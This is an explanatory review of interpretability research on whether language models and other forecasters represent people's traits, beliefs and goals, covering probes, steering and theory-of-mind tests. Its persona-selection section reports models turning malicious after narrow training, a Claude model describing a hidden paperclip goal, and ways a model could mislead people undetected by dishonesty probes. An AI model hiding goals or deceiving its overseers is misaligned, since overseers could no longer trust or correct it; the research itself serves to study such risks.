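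They trained a separate linear probe on each *attention head*, a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models, has 1,024 of these. Each probe was trained on half of the politicians and then ranked the other half. The best head in each model gave a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and averaging the best 32 heads raised the correlation slightly. When the scores were shuffled among the politicians, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

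Karvonen's network was given moves by unnamed players. Here the prompt contains little more than a famous person's name, so the experiment tests what a model has learned about famous people from text about them, not whether it can infer a stranger's politics from what the stranger writes or does.

Shuffled scores are also a weak floor, because a network might know each politician's party and nothing more. The score that this would earn is easy to work out. Suppose that the two parties are equal in size and that every Republican is more conservative than every Democrat, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. Let $r$ be a politician's rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $B$ be 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. The correlation between them is

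$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(B, r)}{\sigma_B\,\sigma_r} = \frac{1/8}{(1/2)(1/\sqrt{12})} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

So party labels alone would do as well as the best heads. The probe would show that a model represents ideology more finely than party only if it ranked politicians correctly within each party, for example by placing Joe Manchin, a conservative Democrat, to the right of Elizabeth Warren. Garg found that even letter patterns in the names of historical figures predicted when they lived, with an $R^2$ of 0.60, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for published probes on language models.

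The test on news outlets is better evidence. Kim and colleagues applied the probes trained on politicians, without retraining, to 400 outlets whose slant human raters had scored. The rank correlations with the raters' scores were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 for the three models. Outlets don't vote in Congress, so the models could not have got this result by memorising voting scores. They must represent something that liberal politicians and liberal outlets share. This may only be a reputation for being liberal, since people write a great deal about the slant of well-known outlets.

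Across 411 political parties around the world, the correlation was 0.53, but it varied widely by country. It was above 0.8 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and negative in some others.

The researchers also steered the models by pushing the most predictive heads in a liberal or conservative direction while the models wrote statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o scored the slant of each statement, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters on a sample. The slant correlated with the strength of the push at 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The researchers also gave Llama a factual summary of a 2023 car workers' strike that took place after its training data ended. Pushing the heads changed what Llama wrote about the strike, so steering does more than retrieve stored opinions.

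A direction that slants a model's writing may have less effect on the decisions it simulates. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions found in the same way and measured the effect on several tasks. The effect carried over well to judging whether a text was biased, but less well to simulating how people would vote. Zhang suggests that models represent political ideology in several partly separate forms. If so, the direction that makes a text sound conservative may not be the one that makes a simulated voter choose the conservative candidate. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering attention heads shifted models' measured political orientation in several languages. This is closer to a decision than slanted writing is, but agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire requires no trade-off,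 while voting means choosing between candidates who each combine many positions.

### Politics from the text of a tweet

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studies a case closer to inferring a trait from behaviour. Tam gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the text of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, one at a time and without their names, and trained probes on the model's activations to identify each writer's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe's AUC was 0.945, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time.

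When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. She points out that AUC and accuracy measure different things, and that many tweets, such as holiday greetings, contain no sign of party. But these points can't explain most of the gap, because the average probe scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would label about 83 per cent of tweets correctly.

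One possibility, which Tam favours, is that the model has information about party that does not appear in its answer. Another is that the probe, which was trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, may have partly learned for itself which words and topics go with which party. A word-count baseline would help to decide between these, especially if each politician's tweets were all in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising individual politicians' habits and slogans.

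The probes did poorly at the earliest layers, and Tam infers that these layers capture little beyond surface cues in the wording. But the probes used the activations at the last token of each tweet. In the first few layers, little information from the rest of the tweet has reached that token, so a low score there is weak evidence of how much the wording reveals.

Tam then changed the activations along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. Pushing them to the left produced a completion that described a proposal for public health insurance as more equitable and effective. Pushing them to the right produced one that called the same proposal a nightmare for taxpayers, and attributed this to a real Republican congressman in a quotation that Tam could not trace. Removing the direction had less consistent effects. Some completions became neutral, while others still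 leaned to one side. The model probably represents party in other ways too, or recreates the information in later layers.

Tam presents these results as showing how models encode information about their users, but the steering shows only that the direction affects the slant of the model's own text. Testing whether the model detects a user's party and adapts its answers to it would require conversations with users whose politics are known.

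The models in these studies were trained first to predict text and then as chatbots, so these directions could have come from either stage. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a base model with its chatbot version and concludes that the chatbot training left the partisan structure intact. This suggests that the structure came from learning to predict text, and that a chatbot's neutral tone is poor evidence that it lacks this structure.

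### What a chatbot represents about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did study users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. To show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, they looked in Llama-2-Chat for representations of four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. No suitable conversations with labelled users were available, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. Each prompt named an attribute, such as "male", and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

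The researchers trained two sets of linear probes. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, "I think the age of this user is" or the equivalent for another attribute, and read the activations at its end. These probes were between 94 and 98 per cent accurate. For the *control probes*, which were between 91 and 96 per cent accurate, they read the activations at the end of the user's message. Because the unfinished sentence in effect prompts the model for the attribute, the reading probes measure what the model can work out about a user when prompted. The control probes measure the information about the user that is present in the activations when the model is about to answer.

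Garg reanalysed the conversations without a language model. Simple classifiers trained on weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters did as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Word-count floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

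All four reading probes were within the margin of error of the floor, and all four control probes were below it. Accuracy rose with depth, and Chen and colleagues had argued from this that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But accuracy would also rise with depth if the probes picked up only the wording, because, as with the tweets, activations at the end of a conversation need several layers to gather what came before.

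The floor was so high because the conversations were written to display the attribute. The classifiers also learned some cues that reflected how GPT-3.5 writes an elderly or a wealthy character, rather than anything about the user. When Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes he could test.

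The floor is between 0.92 and 0.98, which leaves almost no room above it, so small differences in score change the share $U$ a lot. $U$ is 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −0.24 for the education one, though each differs from its floor by only one or two percentage points. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. A better test would use conversations in which the attribute affects what a user says but is less obvious from the words.

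His reanalysis of a different claim, that models represent whether a statement is true, suggests one way to leave room for a probe to outperform word counts. Researchers had trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested it on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. The probe's accuracy on the translations was 0.97, while a classifier trained on word counts from the number statements did no better than chance, at 0.49. A comparable test of a user model would be to train a probe for age on conversations about travel and test it on conversations about cooking, provided that the same words did not reveal age in both.

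Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes inferred age group, gender and education correctly 78 per cent of the time on average. But the participants were very similar: all had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" category of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have been right 82 to 86 per cent of the time on average across the three traits. That guess relies on hindsight, but a probe that tended to answer "adult" and "college" for everyone could have reached 78 per cent while using little information from the conversations.

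The steering results are harder to dismiss. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model to answer as if the user were, for example, old or young, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the users. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right on 93 to 100 per cent of questions when the researchers steered with the control probes, and on 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes, even though the reading probes were more accurate. In one case, the unsteered model listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

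So moving the model's internal state along certain directions changes its advice as if the user were richer or older. Garg's floors do not affect this finding, since they concern only what a probe can read. It is unclear how far the model's internal state moves along these directions without intervention when a poor or elderly person writes to it. In the study, one man complained that the chatbot kept recommending dresses, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. We would expect this if the probe reads the model's own estimate of the user, though it may also have been picking up the mentions of dresses in the chatbot's earlier replies.

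### Information that is present but unused

A network can contain information about a person that doesn't affect what the network does. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested two signals of gender in requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests in two ways. One version had features that linguists find more often in women's writing, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions and "we" instead of "I". The other had the more direct wording associated with men. In a further experiment, they also told the model to sign the document with a common male or female name.

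Linear probes on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the style of wording with 98.8 per cent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Identifying the gender required little inference, since the name was in the prompt and there were only 20 names. A program that looked for the names would have been right every time. The probe probably did worse because it used an average over the whole prompt, and the name was only a small part of that.

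Requests in the style associated with women generally got plainer and less formal documents, most clearly for emails and job applications. But the gender of the name had no significant effect on the documents' length, vocabulary or readability, or on how often features such as hedges appeared. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the gender of the name but does not use it to generate text.

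The output results appear to come from GPT-4, whereas the probes were on the much smaller Llama model, so the study does not strictly show that one network had the information and did not use it. The researchers also measured only certain features of business documents. The gender of a name might well affect other text, such as a reference letter, where the model has to choose between "he" and "she".

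The comparison also bears on whether the models infer the writer's gender. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat wording as a proxy for gender and then produce stereotyped text. But if a model inferred gender from wording and adjusted its answer to fit, a female name would probably have some effect in the same direction, and it had none. A simpler explanation is that the model responds to the style of a request, whoever wrote it. Women would still get plainer documents on average if they more often use the style that leads to them. That would be a real harm, but the model could cause it without representing anyone's gender.

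Kim and colleagues found a clearer case within a single network, Llama-2-7b-chat. A probe could predict politicians' ideology from attention heads both before and after layer 22 of 32. Intervening on the earlier heads changed the slant of the model's statements (correlation 0.54), but intervening on the later ones had no measurable effect (−0.02). This may be because the model's output is already determined before the later layers.

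Steering can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a network respond to a signal it normally ignores. A strong push may move the activations to values that no real input produces. Deleting the trait's direction from the activations on ordinary inputs is a better test of whether a predictor relies on it. In the chess network, deletion should make the forecasts for weak and strong players more alike and less accurate for both.

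## Whether predictors represent beliefs, goals and intentions

It is harder to show that a network represents a belief than a trait, partly because people are usually right about simple things, so the experiment with beakers could not separate a character's belief from the facts. Psychologists studying young children had the same problem and solved it with stories in which a character has a false belief.

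### The false-belief test

In the best-known version of the false-belief test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who has watched this is asked where Sally will look for the marble. A child who considers only where the marble is will say the box, while one who keeps track of what Sally knows will say the basket. The test also needs a version in which Sally watches the move, since otherwise a child who always named the first hiding place would pass.

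Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct represents both what is true in a story and what a character believes. They used BigToM, a collection of stories in matching versions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained linear probes on each attention head, one set to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

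Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Word counts could not easily produce this score. If Noor sees the swap, she believes the statement about almond milk and not the one about oat milk, and if she misses it, the reverse holds. Neither the story nor the statement predicts the label by itself, and a probe that only added up evidence from the two would do no better than chance, so the network must have combined them. It might still have used a crude rule, such as "the newer contents, unless the story contains 'does not see'".

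Without steering, Mistral answered 95 per cent of belief questions correctly when the character saw the change, but only 33 per cent when the character missed it. When Zhu and colleagues steered it towards "true for the character, false in fact", its score on these false beliefs rose to 66 per cent, while its score on true beliefs fell to 85. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 per cent. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. A second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, improved from 47 to 74 per cent on false beliefs, but got both versions right only 38 per cent of the time, up from 37. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek favour the answer that was correct before the change, without making it much better at telling when a character was mistaken.

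### How a network looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about beliefs. In the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to identify what one of them believes a container holds.

The mechanism relies on attention, which lets a token collect information from earlier ones. The token at position $t$ has a query $q_t$, each earlier token $s$ has a key $k_s$, and the weight that $t$ gives to $s$ is

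$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. A token therefore takes most from the earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network then works roughly as follows.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" carry labels for their order in the story: second character, second object.
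2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of both labels, together with a label of its own, second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels travel to the last token of the prompt. There they match the copies stored at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "second drink".
4. The last token carries this label until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses it to find the second drink in the story and fetches the word "coffee".

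Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. To test the account, they ran the model on another story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They then copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. Copying activations from beyond layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. These activations evidently contained "first drink" instead of the word "tea", and the first drink in the original story was beer. An association between Carla, cups and particular drinks would not easily explain this answer.

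Some stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The network then creates another label for who can see whom, and uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about Carla. This appears to be how the network can connect a question about Bob's beliefs to Carla's coffee, though the evidence for exactly what it retrieves at this step is tentative.

Because each container is filled only once, characters in these stories sometimes don't know what a container holds, but they never have false beliefs about it. The correct answer is therefore always either the real contents or "unknown". The same lookup would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't a question about belief. The network can keep separate records for different characters and share them according to who saw what. This is a large part of tracking beliefs, but the main experiments don't test whether the network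 can keep a record that contradicts the facts. Preliminary experiments on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, suggest that Llama uses similar labels there.

It is also unclear how much of the mechanism comes from predicting text. The researchers traced it only in models that had been further trained to follow instructions. On stories that specified who could see whom, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43 per cent of questions correctly before this training and 91 per cent after it. The earlier version may have had the mechanism but been worse at following the prompt, which gave rules for when a character forms a belief.

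### From a belief to an action

To predict people, a model must infer what they will do as well as what they believe. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can get from beliefs to actions, using 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models generated and human annotators approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

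| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The models nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know, yet often predicted that she would act as if she did. A score of 15 per cent is far worse than guessing, so GPT-4o must usually have judged the characters by what the reader knows. Asking it to think step by step raised its score for predicting the next action to only 63 per cent. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away from the snake, without taking into account that he couldn't see it.

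Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting the next action rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and its score for judging actions rose from 25 to 84. The model could evidently work out what Mary knew and use it, but often didn't unprompted. Llama-3.1-405B still judged only 26 per cent of actions correctly after the reminder, so some models have other difficulties too.

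Training on stories may be part of the reason. When a story opens with mouldy crisps, the mould usually matters later, so a model trained on stories might expect Mary to discover it. The model could then be predicting the story well while mispredicting what a real shopper would do.

Newer models do well on the classic false-belief test. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave nearly 100 per cent probability to the container where a character falsely believed an object to be, and none to its real location. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct answer a probability of only 12 to 35 per cent. But GPT-5 scored only 64 per cent when predicting the next action in the everyday stories, so passing the classic test does not guarantee good forecasts of behaviour.

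Results for 2026 models are harder to interpret. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 65 per cent on BigToM's belief questions and 92 per cent on applying mental states, the opposite of the pattern in the everyday stories. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 64 and 88 per cent. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, did slightly better than Luna on both, but Zhu and colleagues list it as predicting only 19 per cent of actions correctly in BigToM's false-belief stories. Such scores depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose and how they ask them.

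A test of both beliefs and goals has a related weakness. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), a character looks for fruit in a nearby box or in a basket across the room. Crossing the room is worthwhile only if she believes the box contains only fruit she dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o represents beliefs and goals, because the model predicts "box" in 85 per cent of cases, so always predicting "box" would agree with it almost as often as a good theory of the character would.

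Other researchers ask whether a model acts on what it predicts about someone else. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a player who correctly forecasts that an opponent will play rock and then plays scissors, which loses. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found a similar gap in 16 models that process both images and text. Instructions to reason about others' beliefs did not reliably change how the models coordinated with them. Failing to act on a forecast is a serious fault in an assistant, but it doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

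### Author, character or current speaker

Even when a network represents a belief, it may be unclear whose belief it is. For example, a novel's author knows the ending, but its characters don't. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found evidence that some representations change to match the role the model is playing.

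They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin between true answers $a^+$ and false answers $a^-$ is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means that the probe rates the true answers as more factual overall. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples turned the margin negative. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that the probe could no longer succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give.

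During some conversations, the improved probe still reversed, and came to rate false answers to questions related to the conversation as more factual than the true ones. Its margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same. One of these conversations was about whether the model was conscious, and in another the model praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Gemma's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, but on general questions it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The researchers had replayed existing scripts to Gemma, which had not produced the conversations itself.

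In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. On this reading, a direction that seems to represent truth may partly represent what the current speaker would call true. They tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer was already in the prompt, so they could not establish that these representations caused the model's answers.

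This makes the probes for Noor's belief harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues interpret their other set of probes, which track whether a statement is true, as detecting the model's own belief. But the narrator in BigToM is always right, so these probes could instead be detecting what the narrator would say. Testing them on a story with an unreliable narrator would help distinguish these interpretations.

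Emotions are easier to study in this respect, because two people in a conversation often feel differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations to find a direction for each emotion. The directions did more than detect emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol, activity along the directions varied with the dose, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

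The directions tracked the emotion that mattered at each point in the text, rather than continuously recording how any one person felt. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't need a continuous record, because attention can retrieve what it represented earlier, much as Llama retrieves Carla's drink. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that they also found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. The directions for the present speaker overlapped with those from stories told in the third person. The network therefore seems to apply a general concept of fear or joy to whoever is speaking, which is an efficient way to predict a text with many people in it.

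These representations also affect the model's apparent preferences. Steering towards "blissful" while Claude read about an activity made Claude more likely to choose it, and steering towards "hostile" made Claude less likely to. These preferences belong to Claude, the character Anthropic trained the model to play, so they are weak evidence of what any particular person whose writing was in the training data wanted.

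### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation for where that character comes from. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They think that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The idea builds on Andreas's argument that a language model infers the state of mind behind a text.

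Their evidence from training concerns what a model learns from a narrow set of examples. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked have gone on to express a desire to harm people, though nothing in the code mentions it. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character. If the model produces output $y$ in response to prompt $x$, and $k$ is a kind of persona, then

$$p(k \mid x, y) \propto p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k).$$

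Suppose a model initially gives 1 per cent weight to a malicious programmer, who writes insecure code half the time, and 99 per cent to an honest one, who does so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. After one insecure program, the weight on the malicious programmer is $0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099)$, or about 34 per cent. If the prompt instead asks for insecure code, and both programmers would supply it 90 per cent of the time, the weight stays at 1 per cent. This fits the finding that models trained on the same code don't become broadly malicious if the prompts request insecure code. Marks and colleagues think it would go too far to treat all later training as this kind of updating.

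The behavioural evidence includes slips that make sense for a character based on people. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that it wanted to make paperclips, the standard goal of dangerous machines in writing about AI. Nobody would have trained it to want paperclips, so the idea probably came from such writing.

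Researchers have found the same internal representations active in the Assistant and in other characters. A feature that controls much of the malicious behaviour in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction existed before the later training, when it represented helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from human text may simply be the easiest to find and interpret. Much of this evidence also concerns lasting traits such as malice or helpfulness, so it reveals less about whether a model tracks a character's beliefs from moment to moment.

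They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and compare several possibilities. On the *operating system* view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the characters. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the *router* view, which lies between these two, a simple mechanism switches between personas to serve a purpose none of them has. There might also be an *actor*, a second human-like persona playing the Assistant, or a *narrative* that leads the Assistant to an ending it didn't plan.

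On the router view, a model could mislead people without simulating a liar. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it could usually simulate Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as he knows it, so a probe for dishonesty might find nothing.

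A coin-toss experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these views. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set a harmless dice problem if a coin lands heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In 50 variants, Claude generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the model before later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Since the text was the user's, the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the predictions of a pure simulator of people tossing coins. On the shoggoth view, the result could come from the network's own preferences; on the operating system view, from the Assistant's traits affecting other text; and on the narrative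 view, from a habit of predicting events that suit the Assistant.

### Mistakes that come from accurate prediction

Using a predictor's forecasts to choose actions can cause errors that do not arise when it only predicts other people's actions, whatever character it simulates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two such errors, both of which can occur even if the predictor fits its training data perfectly.

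One problem arises when people act on information that the predictor doesn't have. For example, a trader might always know whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buy or sell accordingly. The records show only the trades and the profits. A predictor correctly learns that a purchase is followed by a profit, because the trader buys only before a rise. If it simulates the trader, it has to pick randomly between buying and selling, since the records contain both equally often. When it buys, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price will rise and confidently predicts a profit, but it will lose money half the time.

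Researchers call it an *auto-suggestive delusion* when a model treats its own output as evidence of what the writer knows. For example, a language model may guess who wrote a paper and then continue as if the name were right, because people who name an author have usually looked it up. Inferring what a writer knows from the text is reasonable when a person wrote it, but here the name is only the model's guess.

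The other error concerns the simulated agent's future actions. In a game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and any other sequence loses. Suppose that the predictor learns from people who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds. Among winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

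$$p(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\frac12 \cdot \frac14}{\frac12 \cdot \frac14 + \frac12 \cdot \frac12} = \frac13.$$

A common way to get good play from a predictor is to ask it to predict what a winner would do. This predictor will then start with a heart two-thirds of the time, which is an accurate forecast of the winners in its data but bad play. If it started with a diamond, it would then choose two more, because every winner who started that way did. But it chooses its first move as if it would play the rest of the game at random. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence* and say more data of the same kind would not remove it.

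Training the model again on its own games does help. In those games, every player who starts with a diamond wins, so diamonds look better than before. With repeated retraining, the share of first moves that are diamonds rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds and four-fifths, and the win rate rises from 67 to 75, 83 and 90 per cent. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process makes the simulated agent's play approach the best possible and also removes the trader's delusion. They suggest that this may be one reason chatbots improve when developers train them on their own answers. The drawback for anyone interested in people is that the retrained model no longer forecasts the players in the original records, who choose at random.

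## What forecasters of traffic, purchases and markets represent

People often state in writing what they believe and want, but records of car journeys, film ratings or stock orders almost never include such statements. A forecaster trained on these records can therefore learn about the people only from their actions. Researchers have built many such forecasters but have examined the internals of relatively few.

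### Movement and intent on the road

A self-driving car needs to forecast where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, probed three transformers that make such forecasts from each road user's recent movement, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They tested for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user. When one of the networks was given about a second of past movement from the self-driving company Waymo's data, a probe identified the road user's speed class (low, moderate, high or backwards) correctly 94.5 per cent of the time.

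None of the four features concerns what a person intends. Always answering "low" for speed would have been right for 62 per cent of the Waymo examples. A much stricter baseline is possible, because the networks' inputs include past speed and heading, and a few lines of code could work out the speed class from those. The probes show that the networks keep this information, but the networks did not have to infer it.

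The type of road user comes closest to a fact about who is moving. Taş and Wagner steered the networks along a direction for each feature, which they found by comparing activations for opposite cases, such as pedestrians and vehicles. The direction from pedestrian to vehicle lay within 11 degrees of the one from slow to fast, and within 7 degrees of the one from braking to accelerating. Steering a forecast towards "vehicle" was therefore nearly the same as making it faster.

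Steering for speed worked well, and the forecast speeds changed almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Taş and Wagner suggest using this to adapt a forecaster to more or less aggressive drivers. They tested the idea by slowing the recorded future paths to about half speed, and steering cut the average error from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. The test did not include other changes in behaviour that come with cautious driving, such as leaving larger gaps and letting others go first.

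Some researchers use the word "intention" but still measure movement. In *INTENT*, Tang and Ma (2025) define an intention as a person's subjective tendency to take an action or reach a place, but to train their forecaster they label paths as straight, left, right or static according to their shape. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) found groups of features inside a driving model that indicated with 98.3 per cent accuracy whether the car's intended route went straight, left or right. But the model receives that route as an input, so a program that read the input would score 100 per cent.

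A better test would use drivers who approach a junction in the same way, some of whom have set a satnav route that turns there. A probe for intent would have to identify the drivers with that route before they turn, more accurately than a classifier given only their speed and position in the lane.

### Whether forecasters respond to other road users

People on the road also react to each other, and a forecaster that had learned how they decide would have to take this into account. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much several forecasters relied on the people around the person whose path they were predicting. Their measure comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the forecaster's performance when it has only the information in $S$. The contribution of neighbour $i$ is then

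$$\phi_i = \text{average of } \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

taken over all the orders in which one could add the pieces of information. For each forecast, Makansi and colleagues kept the score of the most influential neighbour.

On three standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, that score was close to zero, meaning that real neighbours contributed about as much as randomly chosen people from another time or place. The table shows how removing all the neighbours affected the forecasts of one network design, Trajectron++. It gives the average distance between the real path and the best of the network's forecasts, in each dataset's own units.

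| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in public places (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| People and vehicles on a campus (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| City traffic (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Professional basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

For basketball players, who react to each other constantly, the error rose by 36 per cent. The same design could evidently learn to use other people's movements when this helped enough. Pedestrians mostly keep walking in the same direction, so a network trained on their paths gains little from learning how they avoid each other.

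An average error can also hide large changes that cancel out. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found such changes in models that predict the path a Waymo car took. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the driving. Anyone marked by at least one of them counted as relevant, on average 13 per cent of road users. The researchers then deleted everyone else. This should have made no difference, but the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 25 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the forecasts improved in many scenes and got worse in others.

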